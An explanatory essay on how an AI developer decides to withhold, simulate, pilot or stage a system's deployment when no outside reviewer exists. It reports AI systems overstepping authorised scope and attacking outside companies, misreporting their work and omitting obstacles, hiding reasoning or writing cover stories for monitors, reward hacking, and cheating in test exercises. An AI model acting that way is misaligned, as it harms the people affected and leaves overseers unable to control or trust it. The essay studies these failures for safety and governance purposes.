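# Deciding whether and how to deploy a finished AI system when no outside body can review it

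## The decision to deploy and the missing outside reviewer

Before a company deploys a new AI system, someone has to judge that it is safe enough. Nearly everywhere, the company that built the system makes the final decision, whereas a new drug needs approval from a regulator, which examines the manufacturer's evidence and can refuse. Outside review means examination of a system by a body that the developer does not control and whose verdict affects deployment. At the end of 2026, little of what is called "audit" or "independent assessment" meets both conditions.

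Suppose a company has finished an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person prompting each one. The agent operates an ordinary computer by reading the screen and moving the pointer, and it can fill in forms, send email and pay with a saved card. In the company's own tests it books the right flight almost every time. The testers are satisfied, but they would still like a second opinion from someone with no stake in the result. No public body is required to give one, and any laboratory they hired would be working on the company's terms. The company therefore has to decide alone whether to release the agent to the public and what to let it do.

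### What the company can do

Deployment means putting a finished system to real use by the public, a few selected customers or the developer's own staff. Use inside the developer's company is called internal deployment, whether or not the system is also released to the public.

The company has four options. Withholding means keeping the finished system from outside users, temporarily or permanently. Simulation means running it on artificial or replayed tasks that are meant to have no effect on the world, such as booking flights on a copy of an airline's website that sells no tickets. In a monitored pilot, a small, known group uses the system for real while the company watches closely and ends the trial if a condition set in advance, called a stop rule, is met. Under staged permissions, the company expands the system's authority, or its users' access to sensitive functions, on a schedule as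 evidence accumulates. For example, the agent might at first only fill in the booking form and later also make the payment.

Few companies would use only one of these options. Ours could withhold the agent from the public while it runs thousands of simulated bookings, then give it to fifty customers with payment switched off, then switch payment on for those whose first month passed without trouble. If the stop rule is met at any point, the company withholds the agent again. Most of the decision is therefore about how long to stay at each step and how much evidence is enough to leave it, and a company without an outside reviewer sets both itself.

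### Why nobody may be able to examine it

An outside reviewer can be missing because no body is competent to do the work or because the law assigns the assessment to the developer. A competent body may also exist but need the developer's consent, lack staff and money, or have no power to clear or block a release.

Agents that use computers are a current example of missing competence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, as saying that no standard process exists for testing how safely these agents act in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the final booking is correct, so an agent could get full marks even if it bought a wrong ticket and cancelled it, or typed the traveller's passport number into an unrelated site. Kapoor's point is that evaluators would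 need to see the whole sequence of steps to catch the mistake. This casts doubt on our company's good results, and an outsider who scored the agent the same way would miss the same mistakes.

Reading all the steps is hard. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation group METR, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in all and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that good approaches for overseeing many agents working together were lacking. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item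 reposted by a state senator's office, puts the computing bill at about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits. The model doing the analysis came from the same family as the attackers. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its commentary with some care, but the admissions about method came from the researchers themselves.

The difficulty extends beyond agents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and adds that there is little agreement on which risks matter most or how they would arise.

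### Public bodies that test by consent

The United States has a federal body for this work, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the Commerce Department. It was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Competent outsiders can therefore sometimes examine a system from a developer of that size before its public release.

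It is unclear how much the centre can do with its $10 million a year. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer released reports on the safety of AI systems. In April, Collin Burns lasted less than a week as director, reportedly because he had once worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In July, the White House left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a new White House programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities.

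The centre's independence is in question too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become its informal second overseer, with staff asked to report to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both describe growing White House oversight. Critics fear that findings will be softened to suit the administration or the industry. Others think the centre will gain prominence and perhaps money, and a White House official quoted by The Information attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Either way, the centre would be closer to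 the people who decide AI policy, which may give its advice more influence but make its published findings harder to trust.

Washington can still stop a release. In June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, citing national security, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared its concerns met. Financial Express describes the measure as export restrictions that followed a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. But the block worked through trade controls and a cabinet member's decision, which give a company like ours no procedure for applying and getting an answer.

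Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models by agreement with their developers, is better funded. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. The extra money pays for more testers, but no British statute requires the institute's approval before a model is released.

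### Assessors whom the developer lets in

Where public bodies are weak, a developer can invite private ones. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The same month his company and others signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pact under which, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports, "independent auditors" are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The first result came on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work with the company's internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out the assignments:

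| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); separately, OpenAI's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
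| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and the gaming of rewards | Six weeks from early December; no fee |

Two months earlier, AI Evaluator Forum had published a useful yardstick, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories. It calls for independent evaluators with full editorial control, drawn from several organisations with differing expertise. It also calls for openness about methods and terms, protection against retaliation, and the same access that a company's highly privileged employees have, including candid one-to-one talks with staff.

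OpenAI's terms partly achieve this. It chose several assessors with different specialities. Transluce takes no payment, and its full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Access falls far short, however. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on each request for more material, and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

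In an NPR report that Boise State Public Radio carried as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She wanted assessors to talk to employees because employees point out what outsiders have missed. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

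The critics have the stronger argument about the promise. Mowshowitz still seems right to welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose these four assessors or to let them publish the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publish those limits as an essential part of its agreement. Readers of the eventual reports will at least know which questions the assessors could not pursue.

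For our company, the more important limit is that Transluce has no say over a release. Its published terms allow it to report, take disagreements to the board committee, and say publicly what OpenAI declined to show. Its findings may well influence OpenAI, but a six-week study of OpenAI's tests does not decide whether any particular model may be released. The company being assessed also chooses the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to fix this weakness with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Industry fees would pay for the system.

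### Laws that leave the assessment to the developer

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers can certify their own systems for most of the uses it classes as high-risk, although the Act is often described as if officials had to approve dangerous systems in advance. Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight areas on the Act's main list: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The provider checks its own documentation and quality management against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration of conformity, without an outside body. For biometrics, the eighth area, the provider can do the same if it has applied the recognised technical standards. Otherwise it needs an accredited outside body. AI inside products such as medical devices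 goes through whatever certification the product already needs. If our company sold its agent for screening job applicants, the agent would fall under employment and we would certify it ourselves.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish a safety framework setting out how they assess catastrophic risks and make deployment decisions, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The framework must address third-party evaluation, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor California's equivalent law requires an independent audit. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed follow-up in New York would add audits by state-licensed auditors. The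 state has also founded a $55 million centre at Binghamton University, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) expects to evaluate advanced systems independently and help officials review the companies' frameworks.

California's Senate Bill 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It provides for Independent Verification Organizations, private bodies that can assess AI systems, under a framework that the bill author's office in the State Senate calls voluntary. The state agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to certify these organizations. CIO Dive reports that a companion law sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. From some point in 2027 or 2028, our company could ask a certified Californian verifier for an opinion, but would not have to.

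Of the three states, only Illinois makes audits compulsory. Large developers there must retain an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Law firms and the trade press disagree on whether the rest of the Illinois law begins in 2027 or 2028, but they agree on the audit date. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and the internal controls meant to ensure it. An auditor could therefore find every required document in order even if the company's latest agent is unsafe. Similarly, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) judges that New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

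### Who remains uncovered

Even these duties reach few companies. New York and Illinois both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both reserve their heavier requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million (for the Illinois figures, see Cooley, 2026). A firm that trains only smaller models falls outside the frontier rules. A firm that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must give New York a basic transparency report and notice of serious incidents. It does not have to publish a safety framework, and Illinois does not require it to hire an auditor. A start-up with a capable computer-using agent could easily be in either position.

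The same two thresholds are decisive for developers who publish open weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can then download and run. A small publisher has no reviewer to satisfy, and nobody can recall the files if a later examination finds problems. CAISSI has published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as NDTV notes, and both were open-weight models. Such findings can warn users, but the developer alone decided to publish, and that step mattered most for control.

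Systems kept for internal use get the least outside scrutiny. New York will require large developers to file summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, quarterly under the state's current guidance, but the developers write the assessments themselves. OpenAI is giving its embedded assessors more direct access. Apollo is to examine internal deployment, and Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house, though the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about that model.

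## Withholding the system

A company that cannot tell whether its system is safe can still keep it from outside users. Withholding needs no further evidence and nobody's consent, so it is the obvious fallback for a developer without an outside reviewer. People can support withholding a system without believing it is dangerous, as long as they believe that nobody has shown it to be safe enough and that a mistaken release would do more damage than a mistaken delay.

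### The case for holding back

Supporters of withholding a system argue that deploying it can cause harms nobody can undo. An airline may refund a wrong ticket bought by our flight-booking agent, but if the agent types a traveller's passport number into a stranger's website, no later fix will get the number back. Publishing open weights is the extreme case, because nobody can recall them. A developer that waits too long can usually correct the mistake by releasing the system later, though a rival may have taken the customers by then. Supporters therefore conclude that a developer in doubt should withhold the system.

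The lack of an outside reviewer strengthens the case for withholding a system. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that American drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. A drug company can be somewhat optimistic about its product because the regulator will question its claims, but an AI developer without a reviewer has to question its own. Supporters of withholding therefore put the burden of proof on the developer and treat missing evidence as a reason not to release. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further and asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

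Taken literally, a rule against releasing any system that might cause irreversible harm would keep every new system off the market, because no finite set of tests can rule out such harm. The rule should carry more weight when the possible harm is worse or more likely. The case for withholding is strong for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and much weaker for an agent whose worst plausible error is leaking an address.

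### Until a condition is met, or for good

OpenAI used conditional withholding in the summer of 2026, although it held back training runs and not a finished system. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer while it set higher safety and security requirements for the training environment. It restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August. OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged when it had met them.

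A usable condition for release specifies a behaviour, a test for that behaviour, a passing result, and someone who did not build the system to judge the result. The company should write this down before it sees any scores, or it will be tempted to fit the threshold to the score. It should also set a date to review the decision, so that a temporary hold doesn't become permanent through neglect. "When the agent is safe" is not a usable condition because nobody could tell when it had been met. "When a public body approves it" could mean waiting forever, since no public body has the job of approving it.

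Our company might decide to withhold its agent until it completes 2,000 replayed bookings without paying more than the authorised amount or entering personal data on a site the task did not require. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If the agent errs with probability *p* on each booking, independently of the others, the chance of no errors in *n* bookings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 2,000 bookings without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence, or 1,500 errors in a million bookings. More error-free runs would lower that figure, provided the replayed bookings resemble real ones.

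Withholding a system permanently makes sense when the danger comes from an ability that further training could not remove without also removing what makes the system useful. It also makes sense when no test available to the company could show whether the system is safe to deploy. In practice, a company that withholds one version usually builds another, so the decision may apply only to a single set of weights and not to the abilities they contain.

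### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening text in fluent English. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI published a research paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write false news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it set no test that GPT-2 had to pass before the full model could be released.

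OpenAI then released a larger version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It used the time to monitor for misuse and work with outside researchers, including a team at Cornell University that asked people how credible they found the model's articles.

OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce its work, and they soon did. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had rebuilt the full-sized model and would publish it, but changed his mind after discussions that included OpenAI staff. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. Anyone could therefore download a substitute for roughly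 the last ten weeks that OpenAI withheld its full-sized model.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In the Cornell survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI was more willing to release the full model because this difference was small and the smaller version was already public. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but warned that this rate was too low for the detector to be used alone.

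Many researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger. The outcome partly supports them, since a comparable model circulated for ten weeks without any obvious wave of abuse. But that doesn't show the February decision was unreasonable, because nobody knew then how people would use such a model, and the delay allowed time to build a detector and gather some evidence about credibility. The episode also showed that one company can't keep an ability scarce for long when two graduates can reproduce it for $50,000.

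### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model had done in tests, whereas its worry with GPT-2 had been what people would do with the model. Astra was due in October as part of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI said on 28 September it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend).

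The model went beyond the tasks that testers had authorised and used external tools and services, both without asking first. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done, and showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on reporting its work to users.

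According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said that the model also showed less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. She also spoke of a trade-off. The model's persistence may be connected to the safety concerns, because a model that gives up less easily has more opportunities to look for a way around its limits.

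GPT-6.1 Astra's failure is more striking given its predecessor's results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published earlier in September, describes a test based on the Hugging Face attack that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That perfect score evidently didn't guarantee that the next model in the series would meet the bar. Jain's published remarks give neither GPT-6.1 Astra's scores nor a figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short.

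Jain said OpenAI would look for the cause of the problems, use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

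The replacement seems to have only partly solved the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model's published safety documentation, has a section on "blocker deception", which concerns how the model reports obstacles in its work. According to the card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. Without a published threshold, a reader can't know whether the new model met the earlier standard or OpenAI accepted a weaker result.

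The episode is still good evidence that a developer can hold back a model based on its own tests, even during a commercial race. OpenAI gave up little, however, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra for the seven weeks in between. Withholding a model would be harder if the developer had no earlier model to sell, or if it had to hold the model back for years.

### Models that some staff would never release

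Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. According to the report, which relies on more than two dozen unnamed people, staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

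Their fears concern both training and monitoring. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher predicted that models smarter than their developers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

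If that researcher is right, a company can't just withhold a model until it gets a good test result, because the result might be a deception. It would have to find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, or withhold the model indefinitely. Some of the insiders think researchers will find a technical solution. Others don't, and want the companies to stop training new models.

Two dozen sources show that the debate exists, but not how many employees share these views, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but did not confirm that any model was beyond its control. Some of the concern is on the record, though. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

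Sources also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. That fear counts against keeping the best models in-house as much as against releasing them, because the same executives would decide how the company used them.

### What a withheld model does inside the company

The most serious objection to withholding is that, as Anthropic told Axios, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Events in 2026 support this objection. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so keeping them from customers could not have prevented it. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum.

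A model may have more freedom inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies often use for research. Employees may be able to change a model's instructions or connect it to other AI systems, and an internal research model might run code on company servers or start training runs. A public chatbot usually allows none of this. Companies accept the weaker safeguards partly because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. That is a reasonable response to the risk of misuse by customers, but it doesn't address the risk that a model exceeds its instructions.

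The company may also use the model to build its successor. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry that a model helping to automate AI research could covertly pursue its own goals, gain access to more of the company's resources and influence the models that come after it. They conceded that there was then no public evidence on whether companies were applying advanced internal systems with little scrutiny. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of failures inside companies, but not of a model influencing its successors in this way.

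The law offers limited help. Kwon and Casper examined three sets of rules and one American federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found gaps in all four:

| Rules | Coverage of internal use | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Unclear: research before market entry is exempt, but "putting into service" includes a company's own use | General policy documents; detailed capability assessments only when a company releases a system externally |
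| California's Senate Bill 53 | Explicit, but the law leaves the trigger word "extensively" undefined | Confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Explicit, with the same undefined word | Confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; the names of registered developers but not of their internal systems |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Enforcement begins only when a system leaves the developer's custody | Code, data and weights on request, if officials know which company to ask |

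Assessments are also harder to time for internal systems. A law can require an assessment before each version of a public product is released, but a company can retrain an internal system continuously and connect it to new tools without any release date. The European rules require a new assessment when capabilities change significantly, but the company decides what counts as significant. The two state laws don't define which changes call for an update between the quarterly summaries. Officials therefore depend on the developer to tell them that a withheld model exists, what it can do and when it has changed.

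A supporter of withholding can answer that the hold should cover employees too. Stix and colleagues recommend testing for covert misbehaviour before internal use begins, limiting which employees may use a system, and setting up two internal bodies to oversee that use. They also want companies to share their test results with selected government agencies. These measures would answer much of the objection, but they would also take away some of the research speed that makes an unreleased model valuable to the company, and in most places no law would force it to adopt them all. Keeping a model from the public addresses most of the risk when the danger is that strangers might misuse it, as with GPT-2, but helps much less with a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's unless the company also restricts its own use.

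### Theft, lost benefits and concentrated access

Withholding a system stops working as soon as someone steals the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to obtain them. A developer that sells access to a model through its own servers also risks theft, and often keeps the weights on more servers, so withholding may make theft somewhat less likely. But it could make the consequences worse if the stolen copy is a helpful-only version, or if nobody outside the company knows what the model can do and has prepared for it. Only deleting every copy removes the risk altogether, and OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further work. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, which addresses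 the problem before there are finished weights to steal.

Withholding a system also affects the people who would have used it. They lost little when GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld, because its predecessor remained on sale. They could lose much more if the system could do something no other system could, such as find a treatment for a disease. Supporters of withholding reply that a company can publish a model's work without releasing the model. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. This works well in mathematics because others can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. It would not help our company's customers, who want an agent to book their flights.

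Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying the Axios report, describes a compromise that some insiders favour. The company would offer its advanced models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications, so more people would benefit while it kept the full models to itself.

A company that withheld its system would still decide who benefited from it. Stix and colleagues fear that a few firms could use advanced internal systems to gain economic and political power without anyone outside noticing, and that in the extreme case a small group could use them against democratic institutions. Kwon and Casper point out that internal models shape the next public ones, so outsiders who can't see the internal models can't tell where the public ones are heading.

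Releasing the model would let users, researchers and competitors find out what it can do, but it would not remove this imbalance, because the developer would usually have a newer model in-house by then. A company that withholds a model could tell a government agency and independent researchers some of what it can do. It could also limit its own commercial use of the model, so that withholding it doesn't become a private advantage. If the company refuses to do either, outsiders have good reason to suspect that safety isn't its only motive.

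### Whether holding back makes the first failure larger

Three philosophers have raised a stranger objection. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. From four feet up she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling in the end. Giving her the chalk is wrong, because a fall from four feet may break a few bones and a fall from higher up may kill her. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk:

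1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

Together these premises imply that we should not provide the safety measures. The authors present this conclusion as a puzzle and invite anyone who finds it repugnant to say which premise is false. They write about safety measures in general, but the argument applies to withholding a system if doing so postpones the first disaster while AI grows more powerful.

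Optimists reject the first premise, that failure is certain. Suppose failure has probability *p* and causes damage *D* if the company releases now, and a hold changes these to *p′* and *D′*. The hold reduces expected damage if *p′D′* is smaller than *pD*. With a 50% chance of a failure that causes 100 units of damage, the expected damage is 50. If a hold cuts the chance to 20% but doubles the damage from a failure, the expected damage falls to 40. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on its first premise. If failure is certain, *p* and *p′* both equal 1, and any increase in damage counts against the hold.

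Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to become nearly perfect to keep up with more and more powerful systems. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and each gain in precision is harder than the last, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if AI improved safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period might be enough for disaster. This reasoning is persuasive if development never stops and the risk never approaches zero, because some failure then becomes almost certain over time. It is much less useful to a company deciding whether to spend two months repairing a known fault.

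Others doubt that the first failure is the right thing to measure. The paper itself describes a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, doing so is plainly right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. The paper answers that AI disasters don't follow a fixed list, and that an early one might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. That is possible, but the conclusion then depends on how people react to a disaster, which is hard to predict.

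Another response is to limit the damage when a failure occurs. The paper questions whether this can work against the most powerful systems and warns that such measures may also delay the failure. It makes an exception for measures that both make a failure less likely and limit the damage if one happens. OpenAI's decision to cut off its models' internet access before it resumed training in the autumn seems to be one such measure, since it makes some failures less likely and limits how far others can spread.

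A simpler version of the objection, which people often make, is that small early failures people can learn from are better than large late ones. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, although they say other definitions would also work. Nobody would choose a disaster of that size as a lesson. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to the kind of failure people have in mind, and OpenAI did learn from it. The company paused training, tightened its controls and built a new test. But the models responsible were unreleased, so the lesson did not require a public release. The lesson was also incomplete, since GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in tests only two months later.

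Whether withholding a system makes the first failure larger depends mainly on what the developer does in the meantime. If it stops building more powerful systems while it repairs the withheld one, the potential failure does not grow. If it keeps the model from customers but uses it to build a stronger successor, the third premise may well be true, and the company will have postponed the failure without making it less severe.

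## Testing the system in simulation before anyone uses it

While a company withholds a system, it can gather evidence by running the system in simulation. Our company could have its flight-booking agent make thousands of bookings overnight on a copy of an airline's website, then change one line of the agent's instructions and run the same bookings again. If the copy is properly isolated, no traveller will lose money or have their passport number leaked, however badly the agent behaves.

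The company can also stage emergencies that it could not responsibly try on customers. It can lead the agent to a fraudulent payment page, or triple the fare just before the agent pays. For the most dangerous abilities, simulation is almost the only way to get evidence, since nobody would give a new model access to a working hospital network to see whether it attacks. A bad result is useful even if the simulation is crude. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra gave the company a reason to withhold the model without having to reproduce every detail of customers' work.

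A good result is harder to interpret, because the company has to know how much of real use the simulation reproduced. That depends on the kind of simulation.

### Constructed environments

In a constructed environment, engineers build everything the agent interacts with, such as a website, an inbox and a payment form, and fill it with invented customers. They also write a task and set limits on what the agent may do. Each time the agent acts, the environment returns a result, such as a new page or an error message, and the agent chooses its next step. The engineers record the whole sequence and score it. The environment can be real software on isolated machines, or a second language model can simulate the result of each action.

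Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building one of the most elaborate simulations, a well-defended computer network for a fictional research company. The agent's only goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

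This measures what a model can do when it has time and a clear goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI left out much of what an attacker would meet in a real company. The network had no security staff watching it, no real users and no cloud services, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. A set-up error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks that larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. The test therefore overstates the models' abilities in some ways and understates them in others, and nobody can simply subtract one error from the other.

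Testers also have to check that the system succeeded without cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules of AISI's hacking exercises, in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep such runs from inflating its results. Our company would have to check its booking transcripts the same way.

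### Replaying past conversations

A developer whose earlier model is already in use can avoid inventing situations. It takes real conversations with the old model and lets the new one answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI:

1. They drew a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations, kept everything that came before each message, and deleted everything after it.
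2. The new model wrote the next answer.
3. An automated audit searched the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had recorded before.
4. They fixed a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and recorded how often it occurred. This rate was the forecast.
5. After the release, they applied the same procedure to real conversations and compared the two rates.

If the forecast rate of some misbehaviour is *p* and the actual rate in use is *r*, one measure of the error is the larger of *p*/*r* and *r*/*p*. Forecasting double the actual rate or half of it gives an error of 2 either way.

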